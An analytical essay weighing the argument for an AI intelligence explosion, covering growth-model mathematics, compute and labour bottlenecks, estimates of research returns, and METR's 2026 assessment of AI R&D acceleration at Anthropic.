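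AI systems may also get better at AI research faster than they get better at everything else. They might keep finding more efficient ways to train models while their ability to run a hospital improves much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these as *narrow* and *broad* capabilities. The loop requires only narrow capabilities to improve, but the bootstrapping argument reaches a conclusion about intelligence in general, so it also requires broad capabilities to improve.

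### Generation time

In the growth equation, any growth that is faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose A is the number of automated researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Then

dA/dt = kA log A.

If A starts at 2 and k is set so that the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about 7, 5 and 4 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, but more and more slowly, and their total time grows without limit. A million doublings take about 20 years, and a trillion take about 40. At p = 1.2, by contrast, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years.

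Ord admits that this is a narrow case, which would no longer hold if the researchers duplicated even a little of each other's work. His more important result concerns *generation time*, the time between one AI system and the successor it helped to build. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company trains a model, uses it to develop the next one, and then has to train that one too.

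Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. Infinitely many generations take

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and each doubles A. A then grows without limit as month 24 approaches. If no generation can take less than a month, however, the lengths are 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 and so on. By month 24, the company has completed only five generations, and A is 32 times its starting value. From the fifth generation on, A doubles every month, so it keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

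If there is any minimum generation time, there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds. Only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that, for a process that goes in steps like this, an asymptote requires two things:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

A can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. If it rises by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, it eventually passes every level, and it does so by a fixed date if the time per generation shrinks quickly enough.

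This makes it risky to judge the process by its doubling times. If a company releases one model a year, and the models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4 and 16, a doubling takes 12 months on average in the first year, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. These doubling times match those in the example with an asymptote, but the company still takes a year to produce each model.

The first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time can matter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts that each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave Fermi plenty of time to shut the pile down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to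 reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times in AI can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but developing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The quick improvements change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out unless the slow ones continue too.

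Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs take three months or more. Forethought responds that more efficient training could shorten later runs. But a company that finds a way to train the same model in half the time could instead train for the usual time and get a better model. The more it shortens the run, the less the added efficiency improves the model.

Ord therefore thinks a less extreme course of events is plausible. At first, AI progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the time between generations shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't shrink any further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and then levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit could be well below the highest possible intelligence, since silicon chips or neural networks may have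 their own limits.

He concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because whether there is one depends on the whole future course of the process. Suppose A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth so far would be faster than exponential, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, there would be no asymptote.

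### Falling research productivity

Sceptics about premise (4) often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in agriculture and medicine, and they estimated that it halved about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

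This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but premise (4) can still hold, because acceleration requires only that λ be greater than β. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, far above the threshold for acceleration. If cheaper chips had provided the research labor to design the next chips, progress could have accelerated even though each researcher was achieving less and less.

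The comparison makes the chip industry look slightly better than it is, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that the ratio is lower if only labour grows. For the whole US economy, the same kind of calculation gives a ratio of about a third, well below the threshold. So the paper supports the sceptics if AI research resembles the average industry, but not if it resembles chip design.

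The AI researcher François Chollet objects to the whole bootstrapping argument. In a 2017 essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that intelligence is *situational*, meaning a mind is good at particular problems in a particular body, environment and culture. He says most of what a person can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping because something else would limit them.

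Chollet also argues that we have already seen recursive self-improvement, because science produces instruments and methods that improve science. The number of researchers doubles roughly every 15 to 20 years, and their computers keep getting faster. Yet he judges that fields such as mathematics and medicine make about as much progress in a decade as they used to. His reasons are that the easy discoveries come first, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and each new researcher has more to learn before starting.

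The first argument is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single number for intelligence. But Chalmers's version of the bootstrapping argument needs only some particular ability that improves itself, and AI research might be one. An automated research staff would also have the papers, software and computers its human predecessors had, so the situation could improve along with the minds in it. Chollet could reply that some part of the situation will always improve more slowly than the rest and will limit the overall rate of improvement.

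The argument from science depends on how we measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year makes linear progress in its rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 26% a year. Similarly, scientific progress may look linear if we count important discoveries and exponential if we count what people can do with them.

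People who expect an explosion can't choose their scale freely either. The best case for using efficiency is that it relates directly to research effort, since a system twice as efficient supplies twice as many automated researchers. An estimate of p means less the further A gets from something we can count in this way.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth premises have too little support. He considers sustained acceleration over many generations an extraordinary claim, so its proponents should provide correspondingly good evidence. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite, including the work of Bloom and colleagues, the likelihood of bottlenecks, and the fact that exponentially more computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers can do.

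Thorstad then examines the arguments for rapid growth and finds them weak. For example, Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by saying that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing comparable. But even if this is true of people, they span only a tiny range of intelligence, and the argument works only if the pattern holds far outside that range.

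This criticism clearly applies to Good's 1965 paper. The estimates of λ and β partly answer it, because they come from data and cover a wide range of efficiency gains. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 on predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is slightly more than the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speed-up. That example therefore requires efficiency to rise by no more than it already has, but the rise would have to continue from today's level without the growth in human staff and computers that accompanied it. Thorstad's objection applies fully to any larger rise.

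### Reinvesting in better minds

Yudkowsky thinks historical evidence of this kind leaves out the most important part. He calls the central issue *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gets by using its current intelligence to improve itself. He describes three possibilities, using k (not the k in the growth equation) for the number that corresponds to Fermi's 1.0006.

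If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". He bases the case for this on computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose a system that does w units of thinking about itself gains log(w) units of ability. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908. If the system adds this to its effort and tries again, the gain is log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it. In such a world, a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one would.

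If k is only just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". AI gradually joins an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year.

If k is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's first argument for expecting one comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, he would expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken perhaps ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. His second argument is that people used agriculture, science and computers to become richer and better informed, but could not use them to get larger brains or faster neurons. An AI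 system could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

The argument from evolution is weak evidence about engineering. Natural selection works by small changes to living animals, so a step that was easy for evolution might be hard for a designer, or the reverse. Yudkowsky calls his own version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

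His second argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Bloom and colleagues, whose figures show what happens when a field adds more people with the same kind of brain. If a better mind can find things that no number of ordinary minds would find, as Hall suggested about chimpanzees, past research will understate the returns to machine intelligence. But we don't have evidence of how large this effect is either, and the later, harder ideas might require a better mind just to keep progress at its old pace.

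The IEET article answers worries about diminishing returns differently, arguing that the effort would grow too. Once a machine could do a human researcher's work, companies would see an enormous market, and governments would not want a rival to get ahead. The article compares the likely effort to the Apollo programme. Its general prediction about investment has held up well, since companies are already spending on that scale before anyone has a machine that meets the article's definition.

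This reply differs from saying that p is above 1, because progress that depends on people adding money and computers isn't self-sustaining. The distinction would become less clear if AI earned the money that paid for its own growth. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the software loop, so the two together can accelerate even when software alone can't. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that diminishing returns to research don't rule out explosive economic growth, because an economy could also grow by building more machines to do the work. These larger loops are slower, however, because factories and power stations take time to build.

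People who expect a software explosion have to assume that λ stays above β far beyond the range we have data for, and that better software alone can keep the research going. The second assumption is doubtful if experiments need a lot of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that the condition becomes far stricter if extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute. People who expect an explosion also have to assume that generations can become much shorter, but generation times would need to approach zero only for a literal asymptote.

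Sceptics who expect progress to fizzle out have to assume that the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than automated effort can, that this begins before machines are far beyond people, and that greater intelligence doesn't do much to change the odds. Observing that ideas get harder to find isn't enough. A more modest sceptical position needs fewer assumptions. If p is close to 1, as several of the estimates suggest, ordinary delays could decide whether progress speeds up or slows down.

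## What else the loop needs: computing power, experiments and people

AI systems that were excellent researchers would still have to run their experiments on a limited number of chips. They might also need people to collect data, or to judge results that no program can score. Premise (5) is that no such constraint holds the work back.

### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI systems learn to do 80 days' worth of it instantly. The other 20 days haven't changed, so the company can now finish five times as many projects as before. If the AI systems can do 95 days' worth, each project takes five days and the speed-up is twentyfold. In general, if a share *a* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was,

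speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*).

These are upper limits. If the AI systems do their 80 days of work only ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, and the speed-up is about 3.6.

Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. A company could therefore automate most of its research and notice a modest change, then a very large one soon afterwards. The timing would also be hard to predict, because nobody can measure the automated share precisely enough to tell 95% from 99%.

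The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. If programming took almost no effort, researchers might test an idea much more thoroughly before asking a person to judge it, and might then need fewer human judgments for each useful result. The real limit depends on how far plentiful work can replace scarce work.

### Trading thinking for computing power

Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If AI companies respond by using 5% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.5, and if they use 20% more, σ is 2. A taxi firm has an elasticity close to zero, because a second driver is of little use without a second car.

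A standard formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weights, is

*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*R* is the rate of research output, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or automated. All three start at 1. If σ is 0.5 and compute stays at 1, the formula simplifies to

*R* = 2*L* / (1 + *L*).

Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. Even unlimited labour can't do more than double it. The result is very different if σ is higher:

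| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but it can be quite high. At 0.91 it is about 1,000.

This changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The earlier condition, for full automation and fixed compute, was that λ must be greater than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that this condition is right only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in the formula. With equal weights, λ/β must exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate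 needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two thirds, which cuts the returns to research to about a third and puts them below 1.

If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling. Acceleration can then continue only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even with a ceiling, research at 30 times today's pace would produce a large burst of progress before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down.

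### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could look at how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They estimated σ from the equation

ln(compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

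and got 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

But AI models also grew enormously in those years, so a researcher who wanted to test an idea at nearly the size of the latest model needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate, in which the inputs were researchers and near-frontier experiments instead of researchers and compute, and got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

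An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. Models become 20 times as large, and the company uses 20 times as much compute per researcher. If we measure compute, use per researcher rose 20-fold when the price fell tenfold, so σ is ln 20 / ln 10 ≈ 1.3. If we measure experiments, each one needs 20 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is zero.

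The data are too weak to decide between these. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. Part of the good fit is also automatic, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain it.

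The ratio of one to three is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little public evidence about whether it did.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. I don't think anyone should change their views much because of these estimates, though the disagreement does show that people need to find out whether AI research depends on large experiments.

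### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Critics at Epoch AI argued against a software explosion using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, borrowed from US manufacturing. If labour and computing power have equal weights, this value implies that even unlimited research labour would make progress only five or six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

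Economists' estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having more able ones. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six.

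The other reasons are about the experiments. If a team has 100 ideas for improving a model, testing them all at full size takes 100 full-size runs. Testing each idea with a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run, and then the best five at full size, takes only as much compute as 5.1 full-size runs. Better researchers might also stop hopeless experiments early, or use a single experiment to answer several questions. Whenever they find a way to train equally capable models with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments on those models.

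A sceptic can reply that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, and that more efficient training doesn't increase the number of these experiments. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, which reduced the world's capacity for such experiments. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, who could have partly made up for the shortage.

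Small experiments help only if researchers can predict from them what will work at full size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that researchers had first found the three largest of these advances at tiny scale, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The commenter said each discovery took about as much computing as one modern chip can do in an hour, roughly a ten-millionth of what the largest training runs now use.

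These claims are compatible. An idea can look mildly useful in a small test and turn out to be extremely useful in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because compute was growing so quickly, and might have found others if it hadn't been.

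Whitfill and Wu also point out that shrinking experiments to a fixed fraction of full size gives only a one-time gain. If researchers can always learn what they need from models a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. To keep accelerating on the same chips, they would have to learn from models that are smaller and smaller fractions of full size.

Forethought concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. That seems somewhat optimistic for the lower end of the range, because a thousand times the labour would multiply output by only about 10 if σ were 0.83, compared with about 32 if it were 1. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

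### Why full automation isn't enough

Suppose a company replaces a thousand researchers with AI systems that do exactly the same work at the same cost. Its research is now fully automated, but progress doesn't speed up because the amount of labour hasn't changed. Progress accelerates only if each improvement adds enough research effort to outpace the growing difficulty of the next one. The company might also lack the chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments, or the data to train the next model.

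Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't treat full automation as sufficient. Instead of estimating every possible bottleneck separately, they ask how strongly the whole loop responds to an improvement. Three quantities matter:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows when AI capability rises
- how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency grows

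Acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is greater than 1. Any bottleneck shows up as a fall in one of the three.

The 15% threshold from the previous section follows from a rough calibration in which a 1% improvement in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that improvement raises research effort by about 0.065 × 15% ≈ 1%. This is just enough to produce the next 1% improvement, assuming that efficiency grows in proportion to effort.

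The 9% estimate of the actual effect comes from Anthropic. Its models' scores rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the effect of AI was negligible at the start, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but was getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports the conclusion that the loop was still too weak. But the 9% gain per point is an average over all 16 points, and recent points probably contributed more than early ones. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%.

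The threshold is just as uncertain. It would be about 40% with the lowest estimate of efficiency growth they list and about 7% with the highest. At 7%, the loop would already be strong enough, so "not yet" is a reasonable but uncertain reading of the evidence.

Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration very loose in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for METR, the AI evaluation organisation where they work. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

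### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of AI research labour would combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He argues that an explosion needs both, because otherwise enough copies of a weak researcher could replace a brilliant one.

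Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 400. AI can do 80% of the tasks, and every result needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. The people do the remaining 20%, and the company gets as much done as 500 researchers would. The effect of further progress depends on its kind:

| Change | Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Total output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
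| None | 80% | 400 | 500 |
| Capability only | 99% | 400 | 500 |
| Efficiency only | 80% | 800 | 500 |
| Some of both | 90% | 800 | 900 |

Greater capability alone doesn't help here because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Nor does greater efficiency alone, because people can't do their 20% of the work fast enough to keep up. In Tadepalli's own model, tasks can partly substitute for one another, so either kind of progress could help for a while, but the slower one eventually limits the overall rate.

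Tadepalli then estimates whether each kind is improving quickly enough. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do 10% of the work before a doubling, they would have to do about 4% after it. He attributes slightly under half of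 the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45, again with a threshold of 1.

Both central estimates are above the threshold, but both ranges extend below it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He cautions against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

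A more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the draws. If this is right, the most commonly reported figures, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes, are little help in assessing the more likely bottleneck. It would be more useful to know how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. The estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli uses range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. He calculates that knowing this number would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

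Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't test the objection that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It shows what would happen if AI labour were the only constraint. But it also leaves out some of the benefit of superhuman research judgment, because it treats that judgment only as a way to do an existing task more efficiently. Unlike earlier models, it never reaches full automation. People always do some of the work, yet progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough. Full automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, and in this model an explosion can happen without it.

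### Chips, power and tests in the world

If AI research can't advance without more compute, its long-run pace depends on how quickly people can build and power data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Research limited by compute could therefore still speed up considerably, but the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining unless AI itself supplied the extra chips.

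That growth may also slow. Spending that triples every year rises 243-fold in five years, and no economy could pay for that indefinitely. Power supply and public opposition could also limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

The main reply is that AI may speed up hardware too. One way is through the economic loops from the previous section, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, just above the threshold.

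AI systems could also help design better chips, and past returns to chip research have been high. But new chips have to be manufactured before anyone can use them, so this loop would be slower than the software loop, though it might keep going longer.

Peter Bentley makes a broader objection in Live Science, arguing that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and its hardware, and "test it exhaustively in real world settings". The hardware requirement seems too strong, since a company can train a better model on the chips it already has. The point about testing is harder to answer. If an AI system had to learn how to grow more wheat, a thousand copies could plan a thousand field trials at once, but each trial would still take months because the wheat has to ripen.

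This problem is smaller for AI research, because many of its tests run on computers. Bentley's objection is therefore weaker against the claim that machines will become very good at making AI than against the larger claim that they will become better than people at everything. Live Science adds that the resources needed to develop and test each successor could cost more than the successor is worth.

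### What the "self" includes

Salvaggio's central question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is what the "self" in self-improvement is. An AI model improves as part of a system that includes people who choose its goals, programs that score its attempts, and sources of new information. Salvaggio draws on Chen and colleagues' observation that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment.

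He also worries that AI agents lack variety, because they are often many copies of one model with the same training. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The 101 advisers who all learned from the same faulty textbook have the same problem. If a thousand automated researchers tend to have the same ideas, a company has much less than a thousand researchers' worth of labour.

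Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from papers submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' human authors found their research poor. The agents didn't respond well to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. Later agents may do better, but the experiment suggests that the missing 5% or 20% of research work may consist largely of judgment, which is difficult to train because it is difficult to score.

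The improving system in the bootstrapping argument can be a single model, a company with its staff and chips, or a whole economy. Counting more things as part of the system leaves fewer outside inputs that could run short. An economy that builds its own chips and power stations doesn't depend on outside suppliers for them, but building them still takes time.

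## What has been measured inside AI companies

The closest thing to the loop in the bootstrapping argument is an AI company that uses its own models to develop better ones. Outsiders usually learn about this only from what the company publishes. But in 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of how Anthropic trains its models and how much compute this takes, and forecasts for future models. They also interviewed employees.

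METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### A steeper line

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

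Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development depend heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

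The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone allow a different reading, in which there was one large jump with Claude Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They make it harder to defend, but a line through a handful of recent models can still change noticeably when someone adds another.

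METR gives two reasons why 1.9 might be too high even if all the scores are right. First, the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. METR's *Notes* give an example from March 2026 involving SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the benchmark's tests.

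Second, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 12 points a year rather than 10, a rise of 19 points is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR looked at had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

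A faster pace of progress supports the bootstrapping argument only if AI is causing it. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but steady growth would have kept progress at roughly its old pace, and METR found that the growth hadn't sped up in a way that could account for the change.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this number. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

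Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them would explain why it has lasted. If a breakthrough added 5 points to every later model's score, the index would jump by 5 points and then go on rising at its old rate. For the index to keep rising twice as fast, whatever sped it up has to continue.

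This argument is reasonable, but a year is a short time. If Anthropic made several unrelated breakthroughs and released them in successive models, the result would look much like a lasting change of pace. Some causes other than AI can also last, such as a steady shift of staff or experimental compute towards whatever raises the scores.

METR had other evidence on this question, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.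 He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 80% figure is therefore a judgment by people who know far more than the public, and nobody else can reconstruct it.

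METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Later checks may be easier to follow. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a separate arrangement from October 2026, under which six METR employees work inside Anthropic with company computers. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

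### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic also publishes its own measures. The best known is how much code its staff *merge*, or add to the company's shared software. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged about eight times as much per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

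Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a good deal. One standard way to model it is to treat research as a product of coding and other work:

output = code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*)

Here *s* is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. In this model, that share stays the same when coding gets easier, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*. Output is multiplied by about 1.5 if coding takes a fifth of their time, by 2 if it takes a third, and by 2.8 if it takes half.

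Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, but others at METR disagree. The conclusion holds only if new code is as good and as concise, line for line, as the old code was. AI systems often write longer code than a careful programmer would, and if half the code merged in 2026 is padding, the eightfold increase in merged code is really fourfold.

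Anthropic also tests each new model by having it try to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task matters for building AI, but the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and engineers have already worked hard on the code a company uses for its largest training runs. AlphaEvolve's improvement to one operation, for example, cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

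The same article reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks are closer to research than a speed test is. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, released days after it filed to sell shares to the public, and no outsider has audited them.

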